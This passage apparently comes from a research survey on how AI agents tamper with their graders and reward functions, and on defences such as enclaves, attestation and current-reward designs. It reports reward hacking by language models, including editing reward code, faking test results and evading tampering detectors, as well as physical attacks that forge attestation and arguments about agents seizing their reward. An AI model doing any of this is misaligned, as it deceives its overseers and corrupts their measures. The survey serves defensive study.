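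The Apache example shows why protecting only a list of important system calls isn't enough. A process number looks harmless, and a supervisor could ensure that signals reach the right process without noticing that Apache also uses the number for randomness. Libraries also make system calls, so a program's authors may not know about every call it makes.

Earlier researchers had suggested that a supervisor could check a kernel's results more easily than compute them. Checkoway and Shacham reply that checking may be only slightly easier for complex tasks. For example, to check results about memory, the supervisor might need a complete model of how the kernel manages memory. They also leave open whether a supervisor can check each result when it arrives or must wait for later results to confirm some of them.

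"Iago Attacks" concludes that software for untrusted kernels should be designed for that purpose, with a narrow interface. This favours simple objective components. The `score` function subtracts one number from another and makes no requests to the operating system while doing so, which leaves very little opportunity for an Iago attack. A grader that runs a test suite opens files, starts programs, requests memory and reads the clock. If the agent controls the operating system that answers these requests, any answer could mislead the grader.

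Later work found the same weakness at other interfaces. *Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper* (2022) describes how researchers extended Iago attacks from system calls to any untrusted function that an enclave calls. (TEE, short for trusted execution environment, is a general term for enclaves and confidential virtual machines.) *SIGY* (2024) covers attacks in which the operating system interrupts the enclave with false exceptions and signals instead of waiting for the enclave to make a request.

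Developers usually rely on a toolkit to handle calls into and out of an enclave. *A Tale of Two Worlds* explains that the toolkit must clean up the processor's state and copy inputs and outputs safely at each crossing, but the developer still decides which functions to expose. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) cites researchers who found several vulnerabilities in all the open-source toolkits they tested.

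Splitting an ordinary program into isolated compartments creates similar risks. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022) presents a testing tool that treats one compartment as malicious and automatically alters the arguments, shared data and return values that reach the other. The tool can test attacks in either direction. Both matter for a grader, which is at risk from what the agent sends when it requests a score and from what the agent's program returns when the grader runs it.

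### Remote attestation

A developer who runs a grader in an enclave on someone else's machine can use remote attestation to get evidence that the machine is running that grader. In the AMD design that Asad and colleagues describe, a security processor on the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the virtual machine's initial contents. It then signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key derived from values set during manufacture. The developer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the intended grader.

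A matching fingerprint shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether that code is correct, so a grader with a backdoor would get an equally valid report. The fingerprint also wouldn't reveal that someone had later taken over the grader through its interface, because it describes only the initial contents.

Attestation does not verify that the grader's input is true, so an attested `score` function would still return 5 for the false description of plan C.

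Attestation can help protect the grader's reply. An attested grader can hold a signing key inside its enclave and sign each score together with a fingerprint of the submission and a request number. The agent's side then can't invent a score, reuse an old one, or attach a good score to different work. It can still withhold the score or never request one. If the agent controls the hypervisor, it can also stop the grader, because SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee that a virtual machine will run, as Asad and colleagues note. Counting a missing score as a failure removes most of the benefit of withholding it.

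The connection to an attested machine is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A user could verify a legitimate server but send encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

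### Attacks with physical access

Attestation also depends on keeping the signing keys secret. In 2025, several groups showed that people with access to a server's hardware could defeat enclave protections. In the Battering RAM attack, researchers used a device they built for less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from protected servers, according to KU Leuven, their university. They needed limited access to the server's motherboard.

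Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, worked on systems with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on its successor, DDR5, using less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker has to install a device in the server and control its operating system. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was fully up to date. With these keys, they could sign reports for software running outside any enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for protected AI computing while running the work without protection, and extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

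Attestation is supposed to confirm only that the scoring code is unaltered. With a forged report, someone could run a grader that gives every submission full marks while the developer's checks still indicated the original grader.

The manufacturers exclude these attacks from the threats their products are designed to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives an equivalent response to another attack. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in current processors.

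Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The manufacturers' written threat models don't support this, but many customers use enclaves as if it were true. In a typical cloud, the same company runs the hypervisor and owns the building. Asad and colleagues observe that SEV-SNP requires users to distrust that company as the hypervisor's operator but trust it as the building's owner. Chuang and colleagues found an even wider gap in some blockchain systems, where anyone can add a machine from any location if it presents a valid attestation.

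*Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that attestation reports contain no evidence that the site prevents physical attacks, and proposes certifying that a machine is in a trusted data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly recommends checking which organisation manages the machine. For a grader, relying on these checks brings back some of the trust in people that the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

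An attacker can need only brief physical access. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports for Intel TDX after one short visit to install a device. The rest of the attack ran in software, although the attacker also had to control the host. The researchers suggest that a data-centre employee could install the device, or someone could plant it before delivery.

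An agent that exists only as software can't physically open a server, though it might persuade a person to do so. It could in principle carry out the software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP described in *Mior* (2026). According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, plus a device such as a graphics card. In laboratory tests on one processor, the researchers read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one. AMD's threat model covers a malicious BIOS, and AMD listed new firmware for the flaw in August 2026, with a further update planned for December.

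Few coding agents have that kind of access. If an agent is confined to its own virtual machine, an enclave around the grader adds little, because the hypervisor already keeps the agent out of the grader's memory. An enclave is mainly useful when the agent, or someone who might help it, controls the machine the grader depends on.

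## Agents designed to have no reason to tamper

A boundary around the objective component has to withstand whatever the agent tries, and Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to stop increasingly capable agents indefinitely. They and others have looked for designs in which the agent could tamper but would gain nothing by it.

As the U and Q case showed, this depends on whether an agent judges a change to itself by what would really happen afterwards or by the number its utility function would then return.

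### Three ways to judge a self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved theorems about differences of this kind. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function or policy (its rule for choosing actions) for the next step. The agent can therefore make any change to itself at any time. Real agents have fewer options, so a proof that this agent makes no harmful changes should cover them too.

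Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it does so depends on which function it uses to judge the future, and on whether it realises that a changed agent would act differently:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Result |
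|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Switches to the function that always returns 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will really have | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present function |

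A discount factor γ makes later utility count for less, so a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can achieve a higher total. Switching to a utility function that gives 1 at every step is therefore optimal for the hedonistic agent, however badly it plays afterwards. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before no matter how it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

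The realistic agent foresees that a successor with constant utility would have no reason to win, and the games lost as a result lower the value of the switch under the agent's present utility function. The theorem is that if the agent's initial policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is less reassuring because it is also true of ignorant agents.

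The theorem also covers the U and Q substitution. A false predictor changes which actions the agent will choose, so installing one counts as a policy change, and a realistic agent that maximises U would refuse it. But the theorem does not rule out input tampering, such as altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

However, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct the utility function if they got it wrong. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning and keep the version it has.

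### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to reward functions with changeable parameters, in the paper that supplied the diamonds grid (they released a first version in 2019). At time k, a standard agent chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed from t = k + 1 to the last time step m.

The agent's actions can change Θ_t, so changing it is one way to raise the sum. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation maximises

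Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), over the same time steps.

One type of agent designed to have no reason to tamper uses its current parameters to score every future state, so later changes to those parameters can't directly raise a plan's score. Schmidhuber proposed this rule for the Gödel machine.

The rule leaves open whether the agent anticipates changes to its values. At the next step, it will plan with Θ_{k+1}, which may differ from Θ_k, and it may then abandon its earlier plan. For example, it could push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again. One version of the agent accounts for this possibility when it plans, while another plans as if its present values will determine all its later actions.

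The grid shows how much this matters. The agent starts with the wrong parameters, +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user stands next to the agent's starting square, and corrects the values if the agent passes over the user's square. The agent can also walk around the user or, as before, flip either value. Suppose that there are two rocks and one diamond, and that the goal area has room for them all. Once everything is in place, the rewards per time step are:

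| Course of action | Goal area | Standard rule | Current rule, with the starting values | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, fetch the rocks | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pass the user, fetch the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Set both values to +1, fetch everything | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The standard agent changes its reward function and fetches everything. The current-reward agent that anticipates changes avoids the user and fetches the rocks, because it foresees that if the user corrected its reward function, it would fetch the diamond, which is worth −1 under its current reward function.

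The agent that ignores changes also plans to fetch the rocks, but it expects to carry out that plan whatever happens to its values, so it has no reason to detour around the user. It passes the user, receives the corrected values, makes a new plan and fetches the diamond, making it the only one of the three agents that does the intended task.

The agent that anticipates changes is the realistic agent from the 2016 work, and the one that ignores them closely resembles the ignorant agent. Ignorance looked like a defect in that earlier work because Everitt, Filan and colleagues assumed that the agent started with the right utility function and could only lose it, whereas in the grid the agent starts with the wrong one. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change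 it.

Diagrams in which arrows represent causal influence support these results. An agent can want to change something as a means to reward (an instrumental goal) only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions through that thing to its reward. For the agent that ignores changes, no such chain passes through the future reward function.

The diagrams also show assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Another assumption, which applies to the agent that anticipates changes, is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next.

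Another approach lets the reward function change as the agent learns what the user wants, but makes the expected result of that learning independent of the agent's actions. The agent can treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. Alternatively, the agent can maximise the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Both designs can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, so it might interrogate the user forcefully. With the evidence-based design, the designer must also specify how the user's corrections relate to the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relation from data. If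 the designer gets the relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction that it should have accepted.

### Separate remedies for false inputs

None of this stops an agent from tampering with its inputs, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this problem separately and offer two remedies.

In the simpler approach, the reward function takes the whole history of the agent's observations and actions as input. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a designer can write a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the version of the grid with fake diamonds, the agent would earn reward by stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly, so the result proves that a suitable reward function exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find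 one.

Hibbard proposed the other remedy, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A planner needs an accurate picture of the world to predict what it will see next. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamond before it can cover its lens, and it can later clear the lens. A predictor trained on the agent's observations therefore forecasts them better if it keeps track of where the diamond really is. Covering the lens then changes what the agent sees but need not change the belief that determines its reward.

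This moves the difficulty into the predictor. Suppose one predictor represents 90% confidence that the task is done as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained predictor represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. The agent has no reason to exploit this if it plans as if its current predictor will stay in use, just as it can ignore changes to its reward function. The reward function must still interpret the predictor's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets. Correct interpretation is difficult in a large neural network because nobody has labelled which numbers mean "diamond in the goal area".

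### Blocks that store the reward

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) is a simulated 3D world in which agents can physically tamper with their feedback. Ordinary simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't alter. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward. Pushing one block falsifies the next reading, and pushing the other falsifies all later readings too.

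In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An agent that learned from ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a skilled player gathered apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on each action's long-term value and maximised that advice one step at a time. It mostly gathered apples but picked up a block when its route happened to pass close to one.

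Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a change to the learning algorithm. In state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out one of them, a, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, q. Write δ(s, q) for the supervisor's honest rating, and suppose that tampering adds an amount c that depends on what the agent did but not on what it asked about. The algorithm then adjusts the policy in proportion to

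(δ(s, q) + c) · ∇ log π(q | s),

where the last factor is the direction that makes q more likely. Since the agent drew a and q independently, the average contribution of c is E[c] · E[∇ log π(q | s)]. The second expectation is always zero, because making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total. Tampering adds noise to the learning but does not push it in any direction. In an ordinary algorithm, q and a are the same action, so an action that inflates the rating becomes more likely.

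The results for the apple task, from two training runs for most agents, were:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
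| Rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had no reason to move the blocks, so 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to that level, but much of the reduction came from the earlier step of replacing rewards with approval and having the agent maximise approval one step at a time.

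The detector, a neural network trained to recognise tampering, caught every case when Uesato and colleagues tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to evade it by alternating between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. It stood in for a supervisor who can accurately judge the long-term effects of every action, which would be hard for a person. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about c too strong for many real settings. An action might tamper in a way that raises only its own ratings, and the cancellation would then fail.

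Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a "valid but incomplete" test. A design that tampers in REALab deserves great suspicion, but passing the test is weak evidence of safety in the real world. REALab's agents can't change their own source code, so these experiments don't cover an agent that rewrites the code around its objective.

### Screening experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the principle of judging changes by present values into a training method, MCVL. It applies to learners that store their experience as transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. MCVL treats every new transition as a possible modification of the agent and tests whether the agent should learn from it.

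If the reward in a transition is close to what the agent's reward model predicted, MCVL accepts it. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without. It then runs the two resulting policies and scores each with the agent's present reward model R̂ and value estimate Q̂, both frozen for the comparison:

R̂(s_0, a_0) + γ R̂(s_1, a_1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R̂(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γⁿ Q̂(s_n, a_n).

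MCVL discards the transition if learning from it would lower the score. In a version of the diamonds grid, for example, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner would start collecting rocks. MCVL predicts that learning from this experience would produce a policy that collects rocks, scores that policy by the old values, and rejects the experience.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and on three simulated robots with faulty sensors or hidden bonuses. Across ten runs per task, its final performance on the true reward was comparable to that of an agent trained on that reward, while the same learners without MCVL exploited the flaws. Training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with MCVL.

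In five of the seven tasks, freezing the initial reward model and learning from its predictions worked as well as screening. Screening helped where that model contained errors. In one run with a four-legged robot, the agent without screening pursued predicted rewards far above anything it could achieve, and its true performance collapsed.

MCVL needs initial data without exploits, because it has no other way to distinguish progress from cheating. Without that data, it did no better than the ordinary learner. If the initial rewards already favour the wrong behaviour, the screening will accept more of it. If the scores of both policies are within ε of their true values, accepting a transition can lower the true return of the forecast policy by at most 2ε, but nothing ensures that ε is small.

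In one gridworld test of false input, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a world model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. Without true input, freezing the estimate gave no more protection than locking U did in the U and Q case.

### Does the planner consult its objective?

The guarantees for realistic and current-reward agents assume that the agent already acts on its present objective. In their 2016 paper, Everitt, Filan and colleagues assume that the initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard. Everitt and colleagues write planners that compute R for each predicted state and choose the policy with the highest total. The theorems therefore assume most of what the call path is supposed to provide, namely that the planner calls the function and the result decides what the agent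 does. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also assume that self-modifications don't affect the agent's percepts, which they consider reasonable if "some integrity of the agent's internals is assumed".

A realistic agent that starts with a sound call path has a reason to keep it, so the argument isn't simply circular. If the agent deleted the call to its utility function, its successor would do worse by that function, so it rejects the edit. It also has a reason to protect its predictor and the code that selects plans, which a lock on the utility function alone would leave exposed.

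But the agent can reject only edits whose consequences it foresees. In the model, the agent knows what every self-modification will do, whereas a software agent that rewrites a large program might remove the call by mistake. An intruder or a faulty training process could also remove it without asking the agent. The agent that ignores changes to its reward function is even more vulnerable, because it wouldn't resist someone else's corruption of that function any more than it resists the user's corrections.

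MCVL also depends on the code that calls it, since the training program has to run the check and act on the result. The agents in the experiments could move boxes or limbs but could not edit that program. An agent that could edit it might skip the check, just as it could skip a grader.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that trained models generally won't aim at reward. The objection concerns what the essay calls a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. Training selects for high reward, but that doesn't show that it produces such agents. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans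 mostly pursue other things.

Turner's trash-collecting robot even has a reason not to press its reward button, since doing so would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would then put away less trash. The realistic chess player reasons the same way, but its values are the utility function its designers wrote, while the trash robot's come from whatever training produced. The trash robot therefore has no particular reason to protect the programmed reward function. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope adds that such an agent would probably still want control of the button, to keep anyone from changing its values.

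The REALab results are some evidence on the other side. The agent with ordinary rewards walked past apples to get to the blocks, as a reward optimiser would, at least in that room. However, it was a Q-learning agent, and Turner's claim covers only policy gradient methods. The approval agent that used a policy gradient method also tampered more often than the baseline, but only when it came across a block. Neither result shows what the agents valued. Decoupled approval does not depend on what they valued, because Uesato and colleagues use "incentive" for the behaviour that a learning algorithm encourages, and an algorithm can encourage block-carrying in an agent that has no concept of reward.

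The objection is weaker for other kinds of system. A LessWrong question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, notes that gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is true by construction for a planner that adds up R over predicted states, and the theorems about current-reward agents concern such planners. Language models are harder to classify because they learn about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner's essay acknowledges that it did not analyse this case.

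### When the data cannot settle what the reward is for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about advanced agents that must learn their goal and plan in an unfamiliar environment. Suppose people send such an agent a large reward whenever there are diamonds in the goal area, and leave it to work out why. The agent may conclude that the diamonds satisfied them, or that sending the reward did, and no observation can refute the second explanation. An agent that takes that explanation seriously has a reason to seize control of the reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter add that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

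The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must think of the troublesome explanation, not start out strongly biased against it, and find it worth acting on or at least testing. It must also have some way to reach the process that provides the reward. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary by Towards AI, points out that an AI limited to a few simple actions may have no such way, though internet access could open up many. People will presumably try to stop the agent, so the argument also assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible.

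The assumption about bias seems the most open to challenge. Turner suggests that training may favour goals such as moving diamonds, because the agent is thinking about diamonds when the reward arrives. If so, the agent won't weigh the two explanations equally. But this is a prediction about training, and designers have no established way to guarantee that outcome. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including imitation learning and myopia (planning only for the immediate future), and raise concerns about them. In REALab, agents that maximised approval one step at a time tampered much less than the ordinary agent, but still tampered when a block was within reach.

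A current-reward agent avoids part of the ambiguity because it has the reward function itself and can apply it to imagined states, so it doesn't have to guess the function from past rewards. It may still be unclear whether the function's input stands for diamonds or for images of diamonds. A language model in training usually has neither the function nor a reliable description of it, only the effects of past scores on its weights. Locking the grader keeps those scores consistent, but they still fit both explanations equally well.

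## Reward tampering observed in language models

Language models can read the code that scores them, and in many set-ups they can also edit it. Since 2024, researchers have recorded how models use this access, first in a purpose-built environment and then in ordinary tests.

### An editable reward function

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a curriculum of environments in which the cheating that earned reward became steadily more serious. At first, the model could gain reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. The last environment, used only for testing, gave the model access to a version of its own code and let it edit the function that computed its reward.

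The model trained on the curriculum edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also hid the edit by changing a test that would have revealed it. A model trained only to be helpful made no such attempt in 100,000 trials. Training the curriculum model to be harmless did not significantly change the rate. Training it not to be sycophantic reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

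This behaviour violated the first of the four conditions for a score to matter, that the scoring code is unaltered. In the seven concealed cases, a second safeguard also failed, because the test was as easy to edit as the function it checked.

Critics who read the published transcripts objected that the measure counted every edit to the reward function as tampering. The user had asked only how many training episodes there had been, and the files did not contain the answer. In some transcripts, the model wrote in its private notes about getting the maximum reward without failing the test. In others, the model seemed confused, changed the number for a harmless reason, such as showing progress, and told the user what it had done. The critics also doubted that the scenario made sense, because the file gave every answer the same score and so could hardly have been the reward function in use. A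 member of the research team replied that rewriting a reward function to answer a question about episode counts is objectionable whatever the motive, but agreed that the paper should have described the benign-looking cases.

The objection affects how to interpret the 45 trials more than the comparison with the helpful-only model. Even at a quarter of the curriculum model's rate, the helpful-only model would have made about 34 edits in 100,000 trials, and it made none. So the curriculum made the model more likely to edit its reward function, though the model did not always do so to get reward. Anthropic also cautions that the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for making plans. The study shows that such tampering can happen, but gives little idea of how often it would happen in other settings.

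### Frontier models in ordinary tests

A year later, similar behaviour turned up in tests that nobody had designed to provoke it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how several models, and OpenAI's o3 in particular, behaved on software and AI research tasks. (METR is an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do.)

In a task based on programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reported success. In another task, the scorer compared o3's output with the correct answer, and o3 submitted an object whose own definition of equality made it equal to anything. The scoring function now relied on an equality check supplied by the submission, but its code was unchanged, so comparing the file with the original would not have revealed the tampering.

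A third task asked for fast code for a graphics processor. o3's program found the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time. The scoring rule was intact, but the measured time it used had nothing to do with the work. In the last two cases, the submission could interfere because it ran inside the scoring program instead of separately.

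On HCAST, a broad set of tasks, o3 cheated or tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs. It did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it did so at some point in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, which may also have contributed to the difference.

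METR found the HCAST cases by having another model flag suspicious runs, which people then reviewed. On RE-Bench, people started with runs that had unusually high scores, then read every run of the affected tasks. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of this. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. (On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.)

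METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt for one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports the results. Without an added instruction, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. Asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%, asking it not to "reward hack" gave 70%, and asking it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended gave 95%. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

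METR's scores did not feed back into o3's training, so o3 gained no reward by raising them. METR thinks o3 most likely learned to cheat during training, in environments that resembled these tests. If so, cheating that a grader accepts in training can affect a model's behaviour long after that grader has stopped scoring it.

### Effects beyond the grader

An Anthropic study from November 2025 examined this kind of carry-over in production training, the process a company uses for the models it releases. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the study found that a model could show much broader misalignment after learning to exploit its graders in coding environments. In some evaluations, it pretended to share its trainers' aims or behaved in ways that resembled sabotage. According to Rogero, the affected behaviours included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety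 research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

A false score that reaches the training algorithm changes the model's weights, and restoring the grader afterwards does not change them back. This is a reason to protect a training grader even if its developers could discard any false scores later.

Inoculation prompting worked better in the Anthropic study. The trainers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so the model is rewarded for something its instructions allow instead of for breaking a rule. This changes only what the model learns from exploiting the grader, which remains as exploitable as before. Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why the method works and have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it only as one defence among several.

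Penalising the model whenever a monitor detects cheating is riskier. OpenAI researchers found that models trained this way could learn to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning while continuing to cheat. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function, without penalising the model.

### Models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly use models' judgments of their own work in training, so a model can raise its reward without changing any code. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin by proving that such an agent should always cheat.

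Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a false grade always earns 1, and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, an agent that cheats at every step gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), just as the hedonistic chess player does by switching to a constant utility function. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ/(1 − γ), the honest step lowers the agent's total by at least 1 − r, whatever the value of γ. The proof depends on the false grade always being available and always earning 1.

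Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In a third, it gave no grade.

When Llama's reward for writing summaries was its own grade, its average reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured as overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. A Llama model trained on the external measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when the reward ignored it. Over half of the gap therefore appeared without any incentive to inflate grades, and looks like ordinary overconfidence.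 Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and learn to inflate its grades at the same time.

Neither model could edit the reward rule, which copied the self-grade. The rule ran every time and determined the reward, so the only failure was that the self-grade was false. Locking the rule would not have prevented this.

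### A grader outside the workspace

In May 2026, Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The agents could run commands and edit files in a workspace that also held checking scripts and other grading-related material. A program outside the workspace determined the final grade by recalculating the results using hidden data. An agent could therefore alter the local checks but not the final grader.

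Each run was checked for exploits by applying fixed rules to a log of the agent's commands and file accesses. The most common kind of exploit, at 31%, was sequence manipulation, in which the agent skips required steps or invents their results. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It found that the local checker never loaded the trained model, so it submitted an empty file with plausible accuracy figures. This false submission passed the local check, but the outside grader detected it.

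Leakage accounted for another 24% of exploits. In one such run, o3 found the answers in a metadata file and copied them. The answers were correct, so every grader worked as designed. Tampering with code or settings that affect the evaluation made up 19%.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less emphasis on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. When Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts, the rates rose for all 13 models, including the two Claude models.

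Across all the models, four measures that tightened the environment together reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of task success. One of these measures, removing task-related files that the agent did not need, reduced the rate to 4.1% by itself. It restricts only what the agent can find around the scoring code and leaves the code itself unchanged.

### A read-only evaluator

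In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) made the evaluator read-only and put the opportunity to cheat in the data instead. Seven agents had to build models that predict values in tables. The evaluator scored their predictions on a public test, and the researchers later scored the same solutions on a hidden test.

In the first task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict

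y = β·x + b_e + noise,

where x is the row's features, β a fixed set of weights, and b_e an offset for entity e that the features do not reveal. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate an entity's offset by averaging its known values. The features, the offset and the noise account for about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variation. A model that uses only the features therefore leaves about 60% unexplained on the public test, while the lookup leaves little more than the noise. The hidden test has new entities, for which the lookup is useless.

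In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so a score above 50% can come only from luck or cheating.

Prasad and colleagues classed 57.1% of the results as reward hacking. Half of the runs included a validity rule, an instruction to reject any improvement that came from duplication, overlapping entities or similar shortcuts:

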